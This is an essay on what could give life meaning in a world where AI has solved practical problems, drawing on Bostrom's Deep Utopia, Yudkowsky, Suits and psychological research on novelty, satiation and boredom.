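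Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that are good to have reached from activities that are good to pursue. Curing cancer is a goal of the first kind. If a researcher has spent twenty years working on a cure, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars, Yudkowsky says she should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs the fun of the research. But such a goal can't give a civilisation a lasting purpose, because someone will eventually reach it. A lasting purpose needs activities worth doing for their own sake. Yudkowsky wants the effort, the victory and the experience in these activities to be real. In a race, for example, the runner should be able to lose, should win by running rather than by pressing a button, and should consciously experience the race.

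Yudkowsky agrees with Suits that people need obstacles, but he would be much more particular about which ones. One reader of the essay, who had spent over a thousand hours on the online game *World of Warcraft*, thought it pleased people because the goals were clear and the rewards came in a steady trickle, which he compared to wireheading. A game like that can take a lot of effort without challenging the player much. Yudkowsky wants challenges that develop the player, which fits his preference for complex novelty.

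Another reader, who had tired of such games, complained that an extraordinarily efficient method counts as an invention in the real world but as cheating in a game. Game designers often remove clever shortcuts that players find. But the complaint applies less to chess, whose rules limit how the pieces move but let players invent any strategy within those limits. The best games probably forbid a few things and allow everything else.

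Yudkowsky's demand for real effort is hard to state precisely. He remarks that runners didn't design their own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between the people who built them. When readers replied that nobody designed their own brain either, he answered that he had said "purer", not "pure". On that view, if people redesigned themselves, their victories might be more fully their own than those of today's athletes. But their races would test engineering skill, and someone who loved running might not think that an improvement.

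### Bostrom's five layers

Games are only one part of Bostrom's answer in *Deep Utopia*. He describes a good future life in five layers, and each added layer should satisfy some of the people for whom the earlier ones were not enough.

The first is pleasure. Speaking to Clearer Thinking, he called raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting but said it might be the most important single thing. His unflattering example of a life with nothing else is a junkie on a flea-infested mattress who feels wonderful on a superb drug but whose mind is otherwise empty.

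Rich experience, which Bostrom calls "experience texture", gives the mind something to take pleasure in, such as beauty or an important truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines engineers giving someone the judgement of a great literary critic and letting him spend eternity on the Great Books. His pleasure would be a response to something worthwhile, but he would still be a spectator.

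The third layer is autotelic activity, meaning activity done for its own sake. A machine can't go dancing for someone, because she wants to do the dancing herself. She doesn't need a goal, so she can stop in the middle of a song without having failed.

Artificial purpose provides the goal. Golfers set themselves the task of getting a ball into eighteen holes with what Bostrom calls an "inconvenient implement", and they can succeed or fail at it. The purpose also structures their time, because it gives them a reason to practise today for a match next month. Bostrom points out that the goal has to include a limit on means, as in Suits's definition, or an AI could achieve it for them. But golfers can abandon the goal whenever they like, and nobody needed them to adopt it.

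Purposes that depend on other people are harder to abandon. Suppose that Ann wants Ben to get what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. She can then satisfy him only by doing it, whatever technology is available. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, gave the example of a wedding speech. A speech written by an AI might disappoint the couple, however good it was, because they wanted their friend to think about them. Bostrom says the same of traditions, which a family would not keep up by sending robots to perform its rituals.

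This last layer is the most original of the five because it finds exceptions to the claim that machines could do everything better. A machine can't do a task better than a person if part of the task is that the person does it. Bostrom also expects such reasons for acting to become more noticeable once urgent problems are gone. People might then give more weight to honouring their ancestors or to the beauty of their relations with one another.

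Alexander finds some versions of the idea gimmicky. He imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb does somebody some good. If people formed such wishes only to keep their friends occupied, the friends might well feel humoured. The wedding couple avoid this problem because they would want the speech anyway. Alexander's more natural example, playing in a World Cup that one's community cares about, also avoids it.

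How many of these purposes remain also depends on what people still want from one another. Greenberg mentioned a friend who said she would still rather talk about her problems with him than with an AI, but that she no longer felt this way about all her friends. Bostrom expects AI companions to become very compelling, and he is unsure whether the usual dislike of them is wisdom or just the habit of an older generation. If people came to prefer AIs to one another, they would lose much of the fifth layer.

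### Whether a difficulty one could remove is real

All chosen difficulties face the objection that they are a pretence, since a climber whose machines could lift her to the top of Everest in a second has no need to struggle up it. Alexander answers that people can already go by helicopter, and everyone regards that as cheating. Having an easy way up doesn't make the hard way any easier. Her lungs would hurt just as much, and she would still need to know how to climb ice. Computers have played chess far better than any person for years, and players still find it difficult.

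Nozick complains that a result machine would live people's lives for them. In his thesis, Yorke takes this complaint to apply only to machines that leave nothing for the person to do. Any tool that saves effort takes over part of a task, so if this were always wrong, mending trousers with a sewing machine would be less authentic than using a needle and thread. If Yorke is right, people in a solved world could answer the complaint by keeping some of the steps for themselves.

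Alexander is more worried about sport. People enjoy watching weightlifters partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. Suppose that a computer could predict from a person's genes and training programme exactly how much they would lift in a year's time. The best few lifters would then compete to follow their programmes perfectly, and one might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, whoever could afford the best one would win.

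A forecast would not make the weights any lighter, so the objection is about uncertainty. Knowing the result in advance does threaten Yudkowsky's requirement that a runner should have a genuine chance of losing. Players could choose not to ask for the forecast, just as Nguyen's board-game player leaves the strategy guide unread, but they would also have to keep the rest of their society from telling them, which might be difficult. Forecasts would do less harm to games in which opponents respond to one another. Alexander accepts that a computer might give only odds for a football match, because the weather and many other small things affect the result.

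Danger is harder to preserve than difficulty. Today's climber can turn back, but she can't wish herself home after falling into a crevasse. A Utopian could, unless she had given up that option in advance. Alexander was most taken with Bostrom's brief suggestion that there might be zones without the helpful machines, where people who die really die. He asks what should happen to someone lying in a crevasse there who shouts that she regrets her choice. Perhaps visitors could agree on a safe word beforehand, but that would remove the danger for anyone willing to use it. Alexander doesn't say whether a civilisation should allow zones without a safe word.

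Chosen difficulties are therefore real difficulties, but unlike the old kind, nobody needs the result and failure usually does little harm. People who value struggle for what it requires of them would lose nothing by the change, but those who value it because something important is at stake would lose most of what they cared about. Only purposes that come from other people could replace much of that.

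### The charge of contributing nothing

Bostrom admits that life in a solved world might have less meaning. In his review of Bostrom, Hammerton describes two defences of such a life. The first is that it would be so rich in beauty, pleasure and well-designed challenges that these could make up for the loss. The second responds to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Machines would leave people nothing to produce, but Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good, which people in a solved world would have better opportunities to do.

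Hammerton found the discussion fascinating but wanted firmer conclusions. To say that pleasure might compensate for lost meaning, Bostrom would need an account of how much each is worth, and he doesn't give one. Nor does he systematically defend his view of meaning against its rivals. Both criticisms are fair. The five layers show how many good things could survive in a solved world, but they can't show that the total is enough. Agatonović (2025) objects, more basically, that Bostrom overlooks how closely human meaning and values are tied to work. Games could take over much of work's role if work matters mainly because people develop themselves through it, but not if it matters mainly because others need the result.

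On the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, Bostrom suggested that people could look for inspiration to groups who don't work for a living. He said that young children seem to have a good life of games and friends, and that retired people with enough money and perfect health often travel, play golf and spend time with their grandchildren. A writer at the newsletter The AI Philosopher called this ridiculous. The writer argued that children can play because adults work to provide for them, and that they will work when they grow up, while the retired have already done their share of the work. In the writer's view, a whole population that lived like them would be freeloading, like a student in the writer's old fraternity who left the nightly chores to everyone else.

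The comparison with the fraternity fails in one important respect, because a member who skips the washing-up leaves more for the others, but nobody has to do extra if machines wash the dishes. The charge of unfairness would apply again if the machines were digital minds with interests of their own. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a good future would have to go well for such minds too.

The newsletter also argues that people grow by giving to others, and that things have value because of the work that goes into them. Neither claim depends on fairness, so pointing to cheap machines doesn't refute them. Its best evidence is that children soon tire of a video game once they have cheat codes. But that supports Suits and Bostrom, since the children want the challenge back even though nobody needs them to win. It doesn't show that the effort must be useful to someone.

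Critics may also overestimate how many people now find meaning in being useful. Alexander notes that most of us aren't transforming society and are just getting by. David Chapman (2026) argues in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* that only a minority find their work itself meaningful, while many others enjoy the company at work and little else about it. He thinks people could keep that company in something like a greatly improved version of village life, but admits that some would expect this to feel cramped and repetitive.

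Suits's invented golfer, George, helps show how much of the charge would survive in a solved world. In *What Is a Game?*, George is so devoted to golf that he has left his wife and six children destitute. Suits insists that golf is still a game for George, even though it has taken over his life, and adds that his wife might mind less if he had neglected her for good works. In a solved world, machines would feed and house the family, so George's golf would no longer leave them poor. But his children might still want him at home, and a machine could not replace him there.

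## Whether a repeated experience is worth as much as a new one

Suppose George, Suits's devoted golfer, has learned all that golf can teach him and edits his mind so that he never tires of it. He enjoys his ten-thousandth round exactly as much as his first, and never wishes he were doing something else. Someone who counts only enjoyment has to say the two rounds are equally good. Yudkowsky would say the later one is worth much less, because George learns nothing from it. Appealing to boredom can't settle this disagreement, because George never gets bored.

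Williams and Fischer disagreed about whether someone with a mind like ours would tire of an endless life. Editing the mind to remove that tiredness would not settle how much a repeated experience is worth.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. A new experience costs 5 units and a repeat costs 1, and any experience is worth 1 the first time. If the civilisation buys only new experiences, it gets 20 of them, worth 20 in total. If it repeats a single experience, it gets 100 (charging 1 unit for the first as well, to keep the sums simple). If repeats keep their full value, the total is 100, five times as much as novelty provides. But if each repeat is worth 90 per cent of the one before, the total is

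1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …

which approaches 10 and never passes it, however long the series continues. Novelty then wins with 20.

| Value each repeat keeps from the one before | Total from 100 repeats | Total from 20 new experiences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 95% | 19.9 | 20 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 0% | 1 | 20 |

These invented numbers show the source of the disagreement. Two people could agree on the resources everything requires and on how everyone feels, yet recommend opposite policies because they put different figures in the first column. With the resource figures used here, the policies come out equal when the figure in that column is about 95 per cent, so even a small loss of value per repeat can reverse the recommendation.

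Repeats can still be worthwhile even if they lose value. At 90 per cent, the civilisation would do best to take up nine activities and enjoy each of them seven or eight times, for a total of about 47, more than twice what it would get from novelty alone.

The figure might be below 100 per cent because people enjoy repeats less, which engineers could correct, or because a repeat is worth less even to someone who enjoys it just as much. Only the second reason would matter to George.

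### Feeling bored and being uninteresting

Bostrom uses "interestingness" for a quality that a life or an experience can have whether or not the person feels bored. Boredom is a feeling, so engineers could remove it. But removing it would not make a life interesting, just as raising someone's confidence would not make their beliefs true.

Mr Casaubon, in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, is a good example of someone who ought to be bored and isn't. He gives his life to a doomed scholarly project that bores his wife, Dorothea, whenever he talks about it. *Itchy Feet* (2017), a Queen Mary University of London post on the value of boredom, argues that he should have been bored too, since boredom can help people let go of projects that aren't worth pursuing. But Casaubon's work is a mistake because it can't achieve what he wants from it. George wants only to play golf, and he succeeds every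 day, so Casaubon's example doesn't show that George ought to be bored.

Bostrom thinks a long life might become less interesting as it goes on. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he tells the audience of his fictional lectures that he probably can't interest them as much as a toy xylophone did when they turned one. He adds that they may now be making slower progress in percentage terms, but that perhaps thinking at a higher level makes up for it.

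Whether life becomes less interesting with age depends on how one measures interestingness. A child who knows 100 things and learns another 100 in a year doubles their knowledge. An adult who knows 100,000 things and learns another 1,000 adds only 1 per cent, but learns ten times as much as the child. Most lives become less interesting from infancy onwards if interestingness depends on proportional growth in knowledge, but they may become more interesting if it depends on the absolute amount learned.

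Whether larger minds would help also depends on which measure we choose. Bostrom's engineers could enhance people until they appreciated works as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. By the absolute measure, this would make their lives more interesting. By the proportional measure, it would help only while their minds kept growing exponentially, and Yudkowsky's calculation suggests that the universe couldn't support such growth for long. By either measure, enhancement would give people new works to enjoy but wouldn't make the old ones interesting again, and the old ones might well seem less interesting than before.

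Bostrom also asks whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. AIs could produce art faster than anyone could get through it, but he is unsure whether they would eventually exhaust the space of possible art. If they did, he suggests, people could slightly adjust their criteria for what is interesting so that they noticed ever finer differences. This is hard to accept as a way of keeping life interesting, because a mind that changes its standards until old things pass them has done to its judgement what Peer's exoself did to his tastes. According to Alexander, Bostrom needs the art only to reassure people that they aren't wireheading, and doesn't need the art itself to be interesting. The suggestion may work for that purpose.

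His picture of a life that can no longer grow is more appealing. He compares it to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules within fixed limits but keeps producing new patterns. Such a life would be the same at one level of description and endlessly varied at others. Anyone who says that it repeats itself therefore has to say at which level, and why that level matters most.

Bostrom doesn't think every experience loses value with repetition. A few decades of study might permanently exhaust what a person can get from Shakespeare, but the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. This seems sensible, but it gives no way to work out how many cups of tea are worth one new play.

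The value of an experience may also depend on other people's lives. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, Bostrom spends many pages on whether astronomical populations, as well as long lives, would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. If a life is interesting only when it differs from everyone else's, people share a limited supply of ways to be interesting, and each new person makes the rest a little less distinctive. The size of the population doesn't matter if only the person's own history counts. The reviewer finished the book confused about which kind of interestingness he valued, and many readers would probably find it just as hard to say.

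### Boredom as a signal

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ordinary boredom has much to do with learning. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's essays, he pointed out that quite a few people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. He thought they want a new car every year or a promotion every two years for the status that novelty signals, not because they expect to learn anything. One reply was that these people's lives are less repetitive than they look, because they don't eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. That is true, but it shows only that they like variety, and Hanson was questioning why they like it.

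Another commenter offered a theory that fits Hanson's examples. It holds that boredom occurs when many agents in the brain each signal that the current activity hasn't recently helped them achieve their goals. Boredom would then keep people from neglecting any of their goals for too long. The commenter used this to explain why people seem to get bored less as they age, since they have fewer goals and know reliable ways to pursue them.

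Psychologists have proposed similar theories. Danckert (2023) describes boredom as a signal that what a person is doing doesn't match their abilities and desires. The psychology article *Why Boredom Is Interesting* likens boredom to pain because it is an unpleasant but important warning that someone can't or won't engage their attention in anything meaningful.

If boredom is only a signal of this kind, repetition doesn't in itself make an experience worse, though an experience is worse when it keeps someone from other things they want. George's ten-thousandth round might be a mistake because his children want him at home, but a first round would then be just as much of a mistake. Once someone has met all their goals, boredom would be a false alarm, and they could switch it off without losing anything.

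People may still need boredom to discover better goals. A LessWrong post had imagined editing boredom out of human life once further progress no longer made up for falling short of perfect pleasure. *Against Against Boredom* was written in reply, and its writer compares boredom in the comments to simulated annealing, a method of computer search that sometimes accepts a worse option for a while. A search that only accepts improvements gets stuck at the first option that beats its close neighbours, even if a much better one is not far away. Boredom likewise pushes people away from something pleasant, so that they have a chance to find something better. The original poster answered that improvements might one day become too small to be worth the lost pleasure. That answer is strong in a solved world, since machines could do the searching and tell people what they had found.

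In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, his review of the book, Hanson writes that creatures like us are quite unlikely to stay rich, at peace and in full control for long. In *Work, Play Extremes* he writes that he fears a mostly-play future more than a mostly-work one, because people overwhelmed by music, games and drugs might not build for the future. Anyone who shares these concerns has a practical reason to keep boredom, however much repeated pleasures are worth.

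The signal theory explains the desire for variety without assuming that variety is valuable, so the desire alone is weak evidence that it is. But the theory can't show that variety has no value of its own. Pain is a signal of injury, and most people think it is also bad in itself. Similarly, people may have evolved to want variety because it helped them find food, and may still be right to value it now.

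### Repeats within one life

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) puts great weight on diversity among a person's pleasures. Bramble holds that how well off someone is at a particular moment matters only through its effect on how well their life goes as a whole. On his view, a pleasure that brings nothing new in how it feels adds nothing to the life. His figure in the invented comparison would be 0 per cent, so 100 repeats would be worth no more than one. This gives him an answer to the case of the oyster, whose pleasures are presumably all alike.

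Bramble's critics reply with a case about pain. Imagine someone who has already had one intense pleasure and one agonising pain, and who will now have one of them repeated for ever. If repeated pains add nothing either, it makes no difference to her life which one she gets, which is very hard to believe. Few people would say that a patient's thousandth identical migraine does her no further harm. If repeated pains do count but repeated pleasures don't, Bramble has to explain why the two differ so much.

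Lin (2014) argues that any theory of well-being must accept that a pleasure adds some good to a person's life at the time she feels it. If so, the thousandth cup of tea benefits the drinker while she drinks it, and it is odd to say that this benefit then vanishes from the total for her life. In a later book, Bramble avoids this problem by denying that there is such a thing as being well off at a particular time. Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, finds this denial very surprising, because people talk sensibly about a life that starts badly and gets better.

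These objections count strongly against the claim that repeated experiences add no value. They don't rule out a smaller discount, such as the 90 per cent in the example, but anyone who discounts repeated pleasures still has to say whether to also discount repeated pains, such as migraines.

### Two runs of the same mind

George's ten-thousandth round can't be an exact repeat, if only because he remembers some of the others, but digital minds could repeat an experience exactly. Engineers could start the same program in the same state on two reliable computers, give each copy an identical virtual world, and run them in step. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether this would produce two experiences or only one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

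Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone is thinking of copying a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no hedonistic objection to making it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. He also notes that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then add any pain or pleasure to the world.

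In a 2008 email list discussion of the paper, a contributor who signed as Bruno called this last argument wishful thinking. He thought ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are relatively common and others rare. He is right that an unwelcome conclusion can be true. But Bostrom had already said that the question gets part of its meaning from its ethical consequences, and that without them it might be a quibble about words. Bruno also needs some way to count or weigh occurrences of the same experience, so he comes close to conceding that more of them can make a difference.

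Another of Bostrom's arguments concerns evidence and doesn't depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, even if that is the true temperature, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 because of a fault or an illusion. Under Duplication, far more observers will get 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence for that temperature. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so the two readings are equally common whatever the temperature is, and astronomers could learn nothing about it by measuring.

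He adds that Unification conflicts with common sense, because it implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that has occurred before.

The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts between them, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would finish at the other end of the table, although there was no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two experiences throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, whether we say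 the brains changed places or exchanged their parts. The reply succeeds because Zuboff's puzzle is about where a person is, not how many experiences there are.

If Duplication is true, there must be a point at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a mind, and splits every wire lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, but sliding a thin sheet of insulation along that line creates two computers, even before anyone moves them apart. Before the insulation was added, current could have flowed around a blockage in one half through the other. Afterwards, each half would respond separately if someone gave it different inputs.

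The number of experiences need not be a whole number. Bostrom considers a computer whose logic gates each give the right output only 99 per cent of the time, but which by luck completes a run without an error. If engineers keep making the gates less reliable, even a perfect run eventually becomes mere chance and produces no experience. Any precise point at which the experience disappears seems arbitrary, so he suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually, and that a system might contain 0.85 of a mind. A pain in such a system would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

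Bostrom argues convincingly for Duplication, but his argument concerns how many experiences there are, not how much each is worth. Someone can accept that two identical runs contain twice as much bliss as one and still think the second adds less to the value of the universe.

Unification gives only limited support to the case for novelty, because it makes only exact copies worthless. A tea drinker who remembers yesterday's cup is in a new state today, so her pleasure would count in full. Unification would be a problem for hedonium made of identical minds, but the makers could avoid this by giving the minds trivial differences. If each mind saw ten patches of colour, and each patch could have any of a hundred distinguishable shades, there would be 10^20 different versions of the same bliss. If the universe is infinite, Unification implies that even new experiences add nothing, because they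 already exist somewhere.

### Whether variety is good in itself

To find out whether variety matters apart from boredom, one could ask how much pleasure people would give up for variety. If someone would give up three enjoyable repeats, but not five, for one new experience, that would help us decide what to put in the first column of the table. A choice between a varied life and a repetitive one, both equally pleasant and equally free of boredom, would be as uninformative as the choice between real and simulated lives that feel the same. Most people would probably choose the varied life, but they would give up no pleasure by doing so.

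People asked to compare a repeated experience with a new one get bored themselves, so they may find it hard to imagine a thousand repetitions without imagining the tedium. Asking minds that can't get bored wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever removed their boredom might also have removed their appreciation of variety.

When two strangers hear the same sonata for the first time, hardly anyone thinks the second stranger's pleasure is worth less because the first has already had it. People who object to George's ten-thousandth round of golf therefore seem to care about variety within a life, and they have no reason to object to a million people each playing golf once. By the same reasoning, if two copies of a mind each hear the sonata for the first time, each copy's pleasure should count in full.

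Someone who thinks the second copy adds less must believe that variety makes the universe better even when nobody in it benefits. That belief is coherent, and it resembles Ross's view that a universe's value depends on more than its total pleasure. But it is much harder to apply to suffering, since it seems to imply that a second victim's pain matters less if it is exactly like the first's.

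## What psychology shows about novelty, repetition and challenge

Fischer believes that a pleasure can stay enjoyable forever if its repetitions are well spaced, while Yudkowsky believes that a mind must keep learning to keep enjoying itself. Both rely mainly on everyday experience. Psychologists have tested parts of each claim, but mostly in experiments that last from a few minutes to a few weeks, so they know a good deal about the first few repetitions of a pleasure but nothing about what happens after thousands.

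### Why enjoyment fades

When people enjoy something less after repeated exposure, psychologists call it hedonic decline, or satiation. In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) sort its causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on what they have consumed. All three could affect a thirsty woman drinking several glasses of lemonade. Her body needs each glass less than the last, her sense of taste adjusts so that the lemonade seems less sweet, and she may notice that she is on her fourth glass.

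Bodily processes explain less of why people tire of pleasures than people suppose. Redden (2015) points out in *Desire over Time* that liking for a food can drop within a couple of minutes, long before digestion could affect it, and that people also tire of pictures and songs. In a standard experiment, people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they want to stop, then rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they just ate than for the others.

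People tire of particular things, so variety slows the decline in enjoyment. In one study that Redden cites, people ate over 40 per cent more when the four courses of a meal were different foods than when they were all the same. The amount people eat is only a rough guide to their enjoyment, but in another experiment that measured liking directly, liking fell more slowly when people paused to sample something else. Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2012) review experiments on happiness over longer periods and argue that people can stay near the top of their own range of happiness by varying what they do.

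These results support Fischer's recommendation of a varied mixture, but not a preference for complex pleasures over simple ones, since a change of ordinary food was enough. Redden thinks people probably tire more slowly of complicated music than of simple music, but says researchers have not tested this widely.

The evidence on spacing is mixed. People who ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks didn't tire of it, but people who heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times had regained little of their enjoyment three weeks later. Only the music study began with heavy repetition, so the contrast is weak evidence that the body renews the appetite for food but not for music. The listeners enjoyed their song as much as ever if the researchers first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard during those three weeks. Their weariness seems to have depended partly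 on what came to mind when they thought about their listening.

Several other experiments suggest that satiation depends on how much people think they have had:

- People who count their swallows lose their enjoyment of a food faster.
- People who imagine eating thirty cubes of cheese tire of real cheese sooner.
- People with amnesia show less satiation than others.

In another study, everyone looked at the same beach photograph for five minutes. Some then rated how much they had seen it on a scale that made the amount look high, and they enjoyed the photograph less the next time. Kim (2023) likewise found that the structure of a session affects the decline in enjoyment by changing how much people believe they have consumed. An ordinary carver who counted all 162,329 table legs would probably have tired of carving sooner than one who didn't count.

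Redden reports the direction of each factor's effect but seldom its size, so we can't use his chapter to work out how much value is lost with each repeat, which would decide between novelty and repetition. That figure may also vary from person to person. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, falls steadily or drops quickly at the start. A person's pattern for one thing predicted their pattern for something new, and for the same thing later. MrMind and the commenters who doubted that he would want to keep scratching itches may have belonged to different groups. But someone whose enjoyment stays flat during an experiment may still tire of the same pleasure over several years.

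### Enjoying something again

People also tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an activity. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies, with 3,356 participants in total, on activities that included visiting a museum exhibit, watching a film and playing a video game. In the museum study, researchers stopped visitors as they left an exhibit on genetics and asked them to rate their enjoyment from 1 to 7. They then randomly assigned some visitors to go round again immediately and others to predict how much they would enjoy doing so. Those who went round again enjoyed it more than the others had predicted.

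In some of the studies, enjoyment fell the second time, but by less than people expected. According to The Citizen's *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, O'Brien said that the new option is often better, though a repeat may cost less and still be very enjoyable. In two of his studies, people accepted a cost to avoid a repeat that would have pleased them at least as much as the new alternative.

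People might underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an activity because they forget that familiarity is pleasant, or because they don't foresee how much they missed the first time. O'Brien found more support for the second explanation, because the size of the error depended on how complex the activity was and how many new things people discovered in it. His results therefore support Yudkowsky's view as much as Fischer's. If people enjoy a second visit because much of it is new to them, further visits should become less appealing as they find the remaining details, as Gorman feared for the hundredth viewing of *The Wizard of Oz*.

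Novelty can also come from the way people do something. O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, describes an experiment in which some people ate popcorn with their fingers and others with chopsticks. The chopstick users enjoyed the popcorn more during the first round of tasting, but not during the second. A civilisation that relied on such tricks would need to keep finding new ones.

The pleasure of giving seems to wear off more slowly than the pleasure of getting. O'Brien and a colleague gave people $5 a day to spend for five days. Some had to buy themselves the same small treat every day, while others had to spend the money on someone else in the same way every day, for example by putting it in a café's tip jar. The givers' happiness declined more slowly. In a second experiment, everyone played the same game, and only the recipient of the winnings varied. People tired of the game more slowly when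 they played for a charity they had chosen than when they played for themselves.

Because the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, they have good evidence that giving caused the difference, at least for five days. The result fits Bostrom's view that we are more firmly attached to purposes involving other people than to private ones. But the café staff presumably had a use for the tips, and nobody knows whether giving would stay as pleasant in a solved world, where the recipients already had everything money could buy.

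### Learning and difficulty

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested Schmidhuber's idea that curiosity follows progress. It analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game. In each round, a player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked, and found out whether the guess was right. After some practice with every family, players chose freely for 250 rounds.

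In the easiest family, one visible difference, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined what each monster ate. The second family also had an irrelevant difference, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the monsters' food preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. The researchers told a random half of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families because there would be a test, and told the rest to play as they liked. The table shows how each group divided its rounds.

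| Monster family | Free to play as they liked (186 people) | Told to learn for a test (196 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 33% | 21% |
| One irrelevant feature | 21% | 19% |
| Two features to combine | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

Neither group as a whole preferred middling difficulty. Players who were free to do as they liked leaned towards the easiest family, and those expecting a test spent more than a third of their time on a family that nobody could learn. Some people in the free group did challenge themselves, and 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable families without being asked. In the test group, 88 of 196 mastered all three. The instruction also raised final scores by about 0.28 of a standard deviation, a small effect.

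To find out what guided individual choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value for each player at each point in the game:

value = *a* × (share of recent guesses that were right) + *b* × (recent change in that share)

They counted the last fifteen guesses for a family as recent, and measured change by comparing the earlier guesses in that set with the later ones. A player who improves from 50 to 80 per cent correct has a change of 0.3, while one who is always right has a change of zero. The weights *a* and *b* differ from person to person. The model with both terms best fitted the choices of 74 per cent of the free group and 71 per cent of the test group, so most people seem to respond to their own progress.

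Players who responded to progress did not all seek it. On a standardised scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the test group, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6 in each. Many players must therefore have tended to avoid families in which their results were changing. Of the players who did follow progress, 64 per cent mastered all three families, compared with 35 per cent of those guided mainly by their error rate. But Ten and colleagues identified both kinds of player afterwards from their choices, so other differences between them may explain the result.

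In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 four-year-olds look for hidden characters on a touchscreen. They found that learning progress and novelty both affected where the children went next. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that adults may also respond to progress they can infer from what they know of a task, before their results begin to improve.

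According to Ten and colleagues, some earlier studies found that people prefer intermediate difficulty, in settings as different as trivia questions, infants' attention and judgements of beauty, but others found that people choose whatever is hardest or most uncertain. They suggest that people may prefer intermediate difficulty because they seek tasks on which they are making progress, and people usually improve fastest on tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless. In their own experiment, people who chose moderately difficult families learned the most.

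If that suggestion is right, a moderately difficult activity should lose its appeal once people stop getting better at it. But some chess players still love a close game after twenty years without improving. Ten and colleagues also studied choices rather than enjoyment. They paid players one dollar for up to an hour's work, so someone who kept choosing the easiest monsters may just have wanted to finish. The experiment therefore gives little support to Yudkowsky's claim that learning is the best kind of fun.

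### Lives rich in experience

Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate's *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022) distinguishes a happy life and a meaningful life from a psychologically rich one, which is full of varied and interesting experiences that change a person's outlook. A rich life can include a good deal of discomfort. Oishi and other colleagues had earlier asked more than 3,000 people in nine countries which of the three they would choose if they could have only one. The happy life was the most popular, and depending on the country, about 7 to 17 per cent chose the rich one.

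The people who chose the rich life were apparently willing to give up some happiness for variety. They seem to be a minority everywhere. But we can't tell from the question how much happiness they would give up, and some of them may have assumed that an interesting life would also be happy. Most of the other research on rich lives is correlational. For example, people who score high on openness to experience report richer lives, but their personality may affect both what they do and how they describe it.

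### Wanting without liking

The popular image of wireheading comes from an experiment on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University described fifteen rats with electrodes in their brains. Each rat could press a lever to give itself a brief electric current. The effect depended on where the electrode was, and some rats soon lost interest, but one pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation, and some pressed for stimulation until they starved.

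The few human cases give reason to doubt that these rats were in ecstasy. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, reported in 1963 on a man with narcolepsy who could stimulate several places in his own brain. The patient pressed one button far more than the others, and said it made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. He could never reach it, and explained that his sometimes frantic pressing was an attempt to get there. Another of Heath's patients, known as B-19, pressed about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took the device away. Heath was using the electrodes to try to change this man's sexual orientation, which makes the case ethically indefensible and scientifically weak.

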